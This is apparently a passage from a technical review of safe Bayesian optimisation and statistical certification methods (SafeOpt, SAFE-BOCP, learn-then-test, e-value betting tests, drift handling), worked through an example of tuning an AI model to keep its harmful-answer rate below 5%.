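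When SafeOpt had the right kernel and a valid norm bound, it had no violations and reached about 83% of the best value in 20 rounds. SAFE-BOCP, with a 10% limit on the violation rate, reached 84.5%. Allowing violations gained very little in that case, so the main reason to use SAFE-BOCP is that users can rarely supply the right kernel and a valid norm bound.

The pattern was similar with more realistic data. In a film recommendation test with ten users, SafeOpt recommended some films that users had rated below the threshold, although it was supposed to recommend none. SAFE-BOCP kept the share of such films within each chosen limit. In a simulated chemical reaction with noisy readings, the noisy version of SAFE-BOCP met its requirement at every noise level. SafeOpt met its requirement only when the noise was large, because more noise makes it use wider margins.

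The safety function stayed fixed in all of these experiments, so only the proof supports using the method under drift. The proof assumes little, so it seems sufficient for the violation limit. It is unclear how helpful the assistant would remain if it changed often and the fallback had to run after every change.

### When safety depends on an unobserved baseline

Sometimes the company can't observe directly whether a round was safe. In the blood-pressure trial described at the beginning, a new treatment is safe if the patient does no worse, within a tolerance, than under standard care. But a patient who gets the new treatment doesn't also get the standard one. A language-model company can often avoid this problem by running two configurations on the same prompt, but not for outcomes that depend on the user, such as whether someone follows dangerous advice.

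Avery and colleagues estimate the missing outcome from earlier patients who received standard care:

1. Split the earlier patients into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Fit a predictor of the outcome to the training set.
3. Record how far the actual outcomes in the calibration set lie above the predictions.
4. For each new patient, add a high quantile of these errors to the prediction. The true outcome under standard care exceeds this upper bound with probability at most $\epsilon$.
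5. Count the round as safe if the new treatment does at least as well as the upper bound minus the tolerance.

Steps 4 and 5 judge each round against an estimate of the outcome under standard care, so some violations go unrecorded. To compensate, Avery and colleagues lower the limit they give to SAFE-BOCP from $\alpha$ to

$$\alpha' = \frac{\alpha-\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}.$$

With $\alpha=10\%$ and $\epsilon=1\%$, the stricter limit is 9.1%. With an original limit of 5% and four estimated outcomes, each with a 1% chance of error, it drops to about 1%, which allows almost no violations.

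Using an estimate also makes the method sensitive to drift again. The upper bound is valid only if the calibration patients resemble the new ones. If they differ in known characteristics, Avery and colleagues give each calibration patient a weight,

$$w_i = \frac{\text{probability of such a patient now}}{\text{probability of such a patient in the calibration data}}.$$

Suppose a company's calibration data contain 10% harmful requests and its current traffic contains 20%. Each harmful request in the data then gets a weight of $0.2/0.1 = 2$, and each other request gets a weight of $0.8/0.9 \approx 0.89$. These weights correct for a change in who uses the system or what they ask, but not for a model update that changes the response to the same request.

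When Avery and colleagues detect a sudden shift, such as a trial moving to another hospital, they pause the search, observe new patients and recalculate the weights. For gradual drift, they reduce the weight of older data and give standard care in every other round to obtain fresh calibration data, which uses up half of the rounds. Both procedures require the user to detect or know what kind of shift is happening.

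Avery and colleagues tested their method on the film data, the chemical-reaction simulator and artificial functions, with ten random seeds each. It kept violations below the 10% limit, and only a few of the recorded violations were real. An otherwise identical algorithm that knew the baseline outcome came closer to the limit because it could be less cautious. As the tolerance increased, their method returned to standard care less often and found better values of the objective.

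The film experiment already needed reweighting, because the calibration users differed from the test users. Avery and colleagues tested shifts during the search only on the artificial functions, by moving a background variable from between 0 and 1 to between 4 and 5. With correct weights, violations stayed below the limit after a sudden shift. Because the two ranges don't overlap, reweighting old data can't have been enough, so this result must depend on the 100 calibration points collected after the shift. When the method did not correct for the shift, its upper bounds were no longer valid, and early shifts were the most damaging. In the test of gradual drift, the algorithm was given the true rate of drift, which a company usually wouldn't know.

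Avery and colleagues state their theorem as a limit on the probability of a violation in each round, but their proof relies on a result by Zhang and colleagues that limits only the share of violations over the whole search. A method can keep that share below 10% and still be almost certain to commit a violation in the round after an update. The proof therefore supports a limit on the average rate, which is weaker than the theorem as written.

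### Limiting the accumulated violation

Other methods limit the total amount of violation instead of the number of infeasible rounds. Zhou and Ji (2022), in *On Kernelized Multi-Armed Bandits with Constraints*, define it as

$$\max\!\left(0,\; -\sum_{t=1}^{T} g(x_t)\right).$$

Safe rounds can offset unsafe ones in this sum. If the assistant serves the same number of requests in every round, an accumulated violation of zero means that at most 5% of its answers during the search were harmful. Unlike a count of infeasible rounds, the sum accounts for severity. But each fallback round adds 5 points of slack, so three rounds of refusals can offset one round with a harmful-answer rate of 20%.

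Zhou and Ji use a primal-dual method, the same general approach that swung back and forth across the limit in the language-model experiment described earlier. In each round, it picks the configuration with the highest

$$\overline{f}_t(x) + \psi_t\,\overline{g}_t(x),$$

where $\overline{f}_t$ and $\overline{g}_t$ are upper confidence bounds and $\psi_t$ is the current weight on safety. The weight then falls in proportion to $\overline{g}_t(x_t)$ if that bound is positive, and rises if it is negative. Unlike SafeOpt, this method uses optimistic estimates of safety, so violations early in the search are likely. In return, it doesn't need a safe starting configuration. It needs only some mix of configurations whose average safety value is above zero by a known amount.

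The accumulated violation grows more slowly than $T$ for common kernels, so the average violation per round approaches zero. Zhou and Ji can reduce the total to zero by aiming for a slightly stricter limit, though this lowers performance somewhat. Both results assume a fixed safety function with a known norm bound. The weight $\psi_t$ also depends on the model's estimate of the safety value rather than the raw reading, so if old data make the model too optimistic after an update, the weight on safety can keep falling while real violations accumulate. SAFE-BOCP avoids this because it reacts to the recorded violations.

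In *Primal-Dual Contextual Bayesian Optimization for Control System Online Optimization with Time-Average Constraints*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) allow conditions to change in any way from round to round, as long as the optimiser can observe them before each trial. They prove that the accumulated violation is zero if the search is long enough. But the safety value must be a fixed function of the settings and the observed conditions, with a known norm bound. The guarantee therefore covers a measured rise in the share of harmful requests, but not an unannounced model update. With the earlier prior and norm bounds of 2 for helpfulness and safety, the theorem would also need more than 50 rounds, which exceeds the company's budget.

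In tests on 50 random functions, this method met the constraint on average over 500 rounds. SafeOpt did too, but its accumulated loss in performance was about 62% higher. Constrained expected improvement often violated the constraint on average. In a second test, on a simulated chemical reactor, Xu and colleagues varied the prices of the product and raw materials. The safety constraints didn't depend on those prices, so only the first test shows how the method handles safety constraints that change. *Violation-Aware Contextual Bayesian Optimization for Controller Performance Optimization with Unmodeled Constraints* (Xu, Jones and colleagues, 2024) notes that Bayesian optimisation has rarely been tested on systems with both unmodelled constraints and changing ambient conditions.

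Penalty methods subtract a penalty for violations from the objective and solve an unconstrained problem in each round. *Rectified Pessimistic-Optimistic Learning for Stochastic Continuum-armed Bandit with Constraints* (2022) uses this approach and distinguishes soft violation, where safe rounds offset unsafe ones, from hard violation, where they don't. It cites an earlier penalty method whose accumulated violation grows like $T^{3/4}$. At that rate, halving the average violation would take 16 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many under $\sqrt{T}$ growth. These results also concern a fixed function observed with noise.

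*Beyond Primal-Dual Methods in Bandits with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2024) allows the constraints to change arbitrarily, and the accumulated violation still grows only like $\sqrt{KT}$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $K$ is the number of options and $T$ is the number of rounds. Some option or mix of options must presumably stay feasible, because otherwise no algorithm could keep the total from growing in proportion to $T$. The method also learns about each option separately, without a Gaussian process to relate similar configurations. With 100 configurations, $\sqrt{KT}$ is larger than $T$ for the first 100 rounds, so the bound provides no useful limit for a search of 30 rounds. It takes 10,000 rounds for $\sqrt{KT}$ to fall to 10% of $T$.

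## Can a fresh statistical test certify the chosen configuration, and for how long?

Whatever search method the company used, it can take the one configuration it wants to give to users and test it again on prompts that played no part in the search. This test can provide the final-choice guarantee without relying on a kernel, a norm bound or a slope limit, but it gives no guarantee about the trials run during the search.

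### Why the winner looks too safe

The search results can't provide that guarantee by themselves, because the company chose the configuration partly for its low measured rate. In the earlier example of 30 configurations that all have a true rate of 6%, each measured rate is correct on average, but the lowest of the 30 averages about 3.7%. The chosen configuration therefore appears to be more than a percentage point below the limit, although its true rate is one point above it.

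This bias always has the same direction. Let $p_k$ be the true rate of configuration $k$ and $\hat{p}_k$ its measured rate. The lowest reading can never be higher than the reading of the configuration that is truly safest, so

$$\mathrm{E}\big[\min_k \hat{p}_k\big] \le \min_k \mathrm{E}[\hat{p}_k] = \min_k p_k.$$

The chosen configuration's true rate is at least $\min_k p_k$, so on average its measured rate is no higher than its true rate, and may be lower. Picking the most helpful configuration among those that measured 5% or less causes a similar bias, because an infeasible configuration can pass if its reading is too low. A Gaussian process pulls extreme readings back towards its prior mean, but its probability of feasibility is only as reliable as the prior and the kernel.

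### Learn-then-test

The standard remedy comes from *Learn then Test* (2021) by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues. For the assistant, it works as follows:

1. Run any search and keep $K$ candidates.
2. Draw new prompts at random and collect each candidate's answers.
3. For each candidate, test the hypothesis that its harmful-answer rate is above 5%. The p-value is an upper limit on the probability of a result at least this good if the hypothesis were true.
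4. Certify the candidates whose p-values are low enough, after a correction for the number of tests.
5. Deploy any certified candidate, for example the most helpful one.

If a configuration's true rate of harmful answers is just above 5%, the chance of seeing none in $n$ answers is about $0.95^n$. This chance falls below 5% at $n=59$, so 59 prompts with no harmful answers are enough to certify, with 95% confidence, that a single candidate's rate is at most 5%.

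With 20 candidates, a 5% risk for each test is too high. If all 20 were slightly over the limit and their results were independent, the chance of certifying at least one could be as high as 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk $\delta$ by the number of tests. The number of clean prompts for each candidate is then

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{-\ln 0.95},$$

which gives 117 for $K=20$ and $\delta=5\%$. All 20 can answer the same 117 prompts, because the correction is valid however the results depend on one another.

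Because of the logarithm, the number of prompts needed grows slowly with the number of candidates. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which certifies rules for when an image classifier should answer, corrects for 315 rules at once. Testing that many candidates for the assistant would require 171 clean prompts each. The correction is cautious, though, and *ShiftGuard*'s accepted answers had an error rate of about 2% when the target was 5%.

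A test that allows no harmful answers often rejects good candidates. A configuration with a true harmful-answer rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of giving no harmful answers to 59 prompts. With 400 prompts, the company can allow up to 12 harmful answers if it tests one candidate, or up to eight per candidate if it tests 20. A configuration with a true rate of 2% then passes 94% of the time when tested alone and 59% of the time when tested as one of 20.

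These figures use the exact binomial distribution. Farzaneh and Simeone also give a p-value that works for any loss between 0 and 1. It equals $\exp(-2n(\alpha-\hat{p})^2)$ when the measured average $\hat{p}$ is below the limit $\alpha$. A test based on this p-value is far weaker for rare events and would require 600 clean prompts instead of 59.

Their image-classification example is less convincing than it looks. Over 100 random splits of the data, choosing the configuration with the lowest measured error broke a 20% error limit in 53% of runs, compared with 3% for learn-then-test. But their version of learn-then-test also chooses the configuration with the lowest measured error among those it certifies. If it certifies any, it certifies the one with the lowest measured error overall, so both methods choose the same configuration. The gap could arise only if learn-then-test returned nothing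 in about half of the runs, but in the one run they show in detail, the configuration with the lowest measured error passed easily.

### Testing in a fixed order

If the company can rank its candidates before the new test, it doesn't have to divide the 5% risk among them. In fixed-sequence testing, it tests the most promising candidate at the full 5% level, then the next at the same level, and stops at the first failure. An infeasible candidate can be certified only if the first infeasible one in the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most 5%. The ranking must come from the search data, because using the new results would bring the selection bias back.

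Testing candidates in a single list stops completely if one early candidate fails by bad luck. Farzaneh and Simeone instead arrange candidates in a graph, where a failure rules out only the candidates that depend on the failed one. They apply this method to 100 prompt templates that tell Llama-3-8B how to classify film reviews as positive or negative, aiming to find the shortest template with an error rate of at most 20%. GPT-4 Turbo compared pairs of templates and predicted which was more likely to work. They built the graph from these predictions and results on 1,000 reviews, then used another 1,000 reviews for the tests. Over 100 splits of the data, the graph method found shorter certified templates than ordinary learn-then-test or a single list. Wrong predictions from GPT-4 Turbo could make the search less efficient but couldn't invalidate the guarantee.

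However, that guarantee is weaker than the company needs, because it limits only the false discovery rate, the average share of certified templates that are unreliable, to 10%. If every run certified ten templates and only the shortest was unreliable, the method would meet its target, but a company that deployed the shortest would deploy an unreliable template every time. A company that deploys one configuration should instead limit the chance of certifying any infeasible candidate, as Bonferroni and fixed-sequence testing do.

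### Steering the search towards candidates that can pass

An ordinary search may produce poor candidates for the final test. If the most helpful configuration has a true rate of exactly 5%, it passes a 400-prompt test less than 4% of the time. A very strict filter would pass easily but wouldn't be helpful. *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) aims the search at configurations between these two.

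They begin by calculating the highest measured loss that can pass the final test on $m$ examples:

$$\alpha^{\max} = \alpha - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For a 5% limit, 5,000 examples and $\delta=10\%$, this is 3.5%. Because the search readings are noisy too, they accept a band around this value,

$$\alpha^{\max} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2k}},$$

where $k$ is the number of examples used in the search and $\delta'$ sets the width of the band. In practice, they use a tighter inequality for both formulas. For the assistant, the exact test on 400 prompts gives a target of 3%, and a configuration with that true rate will usually measure between 1.3% and 4.7% during the search.

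Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues use hypervolume improvement as the acquisition function, as Barker and colleagues did, but with a different worst acceptable point. They set this point at the upper edge of the band for the constrained loss and, for the objective, at the best value predicted for any configuration below the band. A new configuration therefore gets a positive score only if it is likely to pass and outperforms the overcautious configurations below the band. The score uses predicted values and ignores their uncertainty. In early runs with budgets of 10 to 50 trials, versions that included uncertainty often tested configurations outside the band.

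After the search, the method discards every configuration that another one beats on every objective. It ranks the rest by their p-values on the search data and runs a fixed-sequence test on separate data. The best certified configuration then meets the limit with probability at least $1-\delta$, even if the Gaussian process was wrong. If no configuration passes, the method returns nothing.

They tried this on four tasks:

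| Task | Limited | Minimised | Configurations tried | Examples in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting income | Error rate | Gap between men and women in positive predictions | 10 | 4,522 |
| Recognising blond hair in photos | Average error | Error in the worst-served group | 15 | 9,981 |
| Generating images of digits | Reconstruction error | Mismatch between the model's internal codes and their assumed distribution | 10 | 5,000 |
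| Classifying news with a slimmed-down language model | Loss of accuracy | Computation | 50 | 2,500 |

In the photo task, the configuration with the lowest average error (4.5%) was wrong on 62% of the worst-served group, and accepting an average error of 8.9% reduced that to 11%. Averaged over 50 random splits into final-test and evaluation data, the guided search beat evenly spaced, random and other Bayesian searches in almost all cases. On the news task, its 50 trials did as well as a grid of 6,480 configurations. The rival method ParEGO found no certifiable configuration in 14% of the runs with the strictest income limit reported for it. Removing the lower edge of the band made results worse in most cases, so excluding overcautious configurations seems to help.

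The final tests were much larger than the company's 400 prompts, and the method tuned at most three settings. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues also chose their limits from the range of losses in the first few trials, and they suggest that users do the same. A company with a fixed 5% limit can't do that, and its search may end without a certified configuration.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

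The tests so far need the number of prompts to be fixed in advance. If the company checks after every answer and stops when the p-value looks good, the risk of a false certificate rises above 5%. E-values allow this kind of checking. An e-value is a non-negative number calculated from the data, and its average is at most 1 if the configuration is infeasible.

Farzaneh and Simeone build e-values with a betting scheme like the one Richter and colleagues used to compare model versions. Here the bettor bets that the configuration is feasible. Its wealth starts at 1, and after each answer it changes to

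$$W_i = W_{i-1}\,\big[1+\mu\,(0.05-h_i)\big],$$

where $h_i$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and $\mu$ is the size of the bet. If the true rate is above 5%, each factor averages less than 1. As in the earlier test, the company can stop as soon as the wealth reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of a false certificate.

With the largest possible bet, $\mu=1/0.95$, the wealth reaches 20 after 59 harmless answers, the same number as in the ordinary test, but a single harmful answer reduces it to zero permanently. A smaller bet of $\mu=0.84$ multiplies the wealth by 1.042 after a harmless answer and by 0.2 after a harmful one. The wealth then reaches 20 after 73 harmless answers, plus about 39 more for each harmful answer. When the true rate of harmful answers is 1%, $\mu=0.84$ is the best fixed bet, and certification takes about 120 prompts on average.

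With 20 candidates, a candidate's wealth has to reach 400 before the company can certify it. The company can give more prompts to the candidates that are doing well, since the guarantee doesn't depend on how it divides the prompts. In a simulated wireless network with 20 configurations, Farzaneh and Simeone mostly tested the uncertified candidate with the highest wealth. With a Bonferroni correction, they needed about 335 rounds to find half as many reliable configurations as random testing found in 2,000 rounds.

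### Using fewer human labels

An automated judge's errors affect any certificate based on its verdicts. The judge described earlier misses 40% of harmful answers, so 59 answers that it calls clean certify only that the true rate of harmful answers is at most about 8.3%. Human labels avoid this problem but take time. Farzaneh and Simeone therefore describe a test that combines a few human labels with many of the judge's verdicts.

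Like PPI++, the test uses the labelled answers to correct the judge. It replaces each $h_i$ in the betting formula with the judge's average verdict on a batch of other answers, plus the difference between $h_i$ and the judge's verdict on the same answer. A poor judge makes the test slower but doesn't invalidate the certificate. An improved version, R-AutoEval+, runs several tests that rely on the judge to different degrees and shifts its bets to those growing fastest. In theory, when the permitted error is very small, it needs no more labels than either using labels alone or relying fully on the judge.

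Whether the judge reduces the number of human labels needed depends on how close the configuration is to the limit. The combined quantity can range from −1 to 2, so the largest safe bet falls from 1.05 to 0.51. At a true rate of 1%, the company would need about 150 human labels even with a perfect judge and unlimited unlabelled answers, compared with 120 using labels alone. At a true rate of 3%, the perfect judge would reduce the number from about 610 to 290.

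In a wireless example with a 30% limit, the combined test certified 94% of the reliable configurations with 80 labels, while labels alone certified 59%. But Farzaneh and Simeone simulated the judge's verdicts by shrinking the true outcomes towards their average and adding a small constant error. The errors of a real language-model judge would be much less regular.

### What the certificate covers

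Each of these certificates applies only to one combination of model weights, surrounding software, prompt source and, where one is used, judge. Farzaneh and Simeone list changes in the data after testing as an open problem. *ShiftGuard* could not verify that its test and calibration images were alike, even though they nominally came from the same source.

The company has to reset a sequential test's wealth to 1 after every known change, because otherwise the old version's clean answers count towards certifying the new one. Suppose the company uses the bet of 0.84 and has seen 45 clean answers when the provider replaces the model. The wealth is then 6.4, and 28 more clean answers will bring it to 20. Without a reset, a new version with a harmful-answer rate of 7% has at least a 13% chance of being certified.

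*Available Guardrails* (2026) measured what happens when a system keeps a certificate that no longer applies. The system can decline requests it is unsure about, and 6.25% of requests in the evaluation pool were outside its scope. When that share rose to 30%, only 75.3% of its answers were correct. Reweighting the old data to match the new mix raised this accuracy to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. Reweighting can't fix a change in the correct outcomes for the same requests. After a small change of this kind, fresh labels brought accuracy back to 91.3%, but the system then answered about half as many requests as before. After a change twice as large, it declined every request.

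Reweighting also requires knowing how much more common each kind of request has become. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026), a study of power grids, points out that this is unknown when the controller influences which situations arise. The study instead uses a fresh sample from current operation. An assistant may well influence its own traffic similarly, for example when users reword requests it has refused.

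If the company can anticipate a change, it can test for it in advance. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) recommends certifying a threshold separately on ordinary data and on data that imitate the expected shift, then using the stricter result. The company could test each configuration on one set of requests in which 10% are harmful and another in which 20% are, and keep only configurations that pass both tests. If the assistant responds to each kind of request as it did in the tests, the certificate also covers every share in between, because the overall rate changes linearly with the share.

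### How long a margin lasts

Like the proofs in TVSafeOpt, a certificate for a rate well below 5% can outlast gradual drift. If 99 prompts produce no harmful answers, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is at most 3%. If the rate then rises by at most 0.1 points a day, it stays within the 5% limit for 20 days. At the same speed of drift, a larger margin lasts longer but is harder to prove:

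| Certified rate | Clean prompts needed | Days until the rate could pass 5% | Chance of passing with a true rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 74 | 10 | 69% |
| 3% | 99 | 20 | 61% |
| 2% | 149 | 30 | 47% |
| 1% | 299 | 40 | 22% |

Certifying a harmful-answer rate of at most 3% or 2% takes about five prompts per day of validity, compared with more than seven for 4% or 1%. With 400 prompts, the company could certify 3% even with six harmful answers. A configuration with a true rate of 1% would pass that test 89% of the time, but would pass the test that needs 99 clean answers only 37% of the time. In artificial tests, *Certify or Refuse* (2026) found that the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the remaining slack, so halving the slack requires four times as many labels.

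If the judge misses 40% of harmful answers, a certified rate of 3% means a true rate of up to 5%, which uses up the whole margin and leaves no time during which the certificate is valid. The 20 days also depend on a daily change bound that nobody can derive from past data, and a model update can invalidate the certificate overnight.

### Renewing the certificate

*Audit-First VAPO* (2026), on training a model with a verifier that makes mistakes, requires a new certificate whenever the answer-generating model or the verifier changes. Each renewal uses fresh data and has its own permitted error $\delta_r$, fixed in advance, and these errors must sum to at most the total $\delta$. If no candidate passes, the system stops applying updates until one does. The company's equivalent would be to switch to the filter that refuses everything.

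The same accounting applies to scheduled tests. To keep a 3% certificate current for a year, the company would need 19 tests, one every 20 days. If it splits a 5% risk of issuing any false certificate equally among them, each test needs 196 clean prompts instead of 99, for a total of 3,724 over the year. Without the split, each certificate would have 95% confidence, but the chance of at least one false certificate during the year could reach 62%.

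A schedule also limits how long an unannounced update can go untested, but it can't guarantee safety during that time. Chauvin and colleagues measured 0.86 changes per endpoint per year in their longer study. At that rate, testing every 20 days would leave the company with an untested version for about nine days a year on average. Change detection could shorten that period.

Instead of testing in batches, the company can label a few randomly chosen live answers every day. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses a small random sample like this to put an upper limit on the risk over a recent window. If the company labels ten answers a day and finds no harm in ten days, the average harm rate over those days was at most 3%, with 95% confidence. If the rate rises by at most 0.1 percentage points a day, the rate on the last day could be up to 0.45 points above that average. The certificate then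 lasts another 15 days, compared with 20 for a test completed in one day. Live answers reflect what users currently ask, but some will have reached users before anyone checks them.
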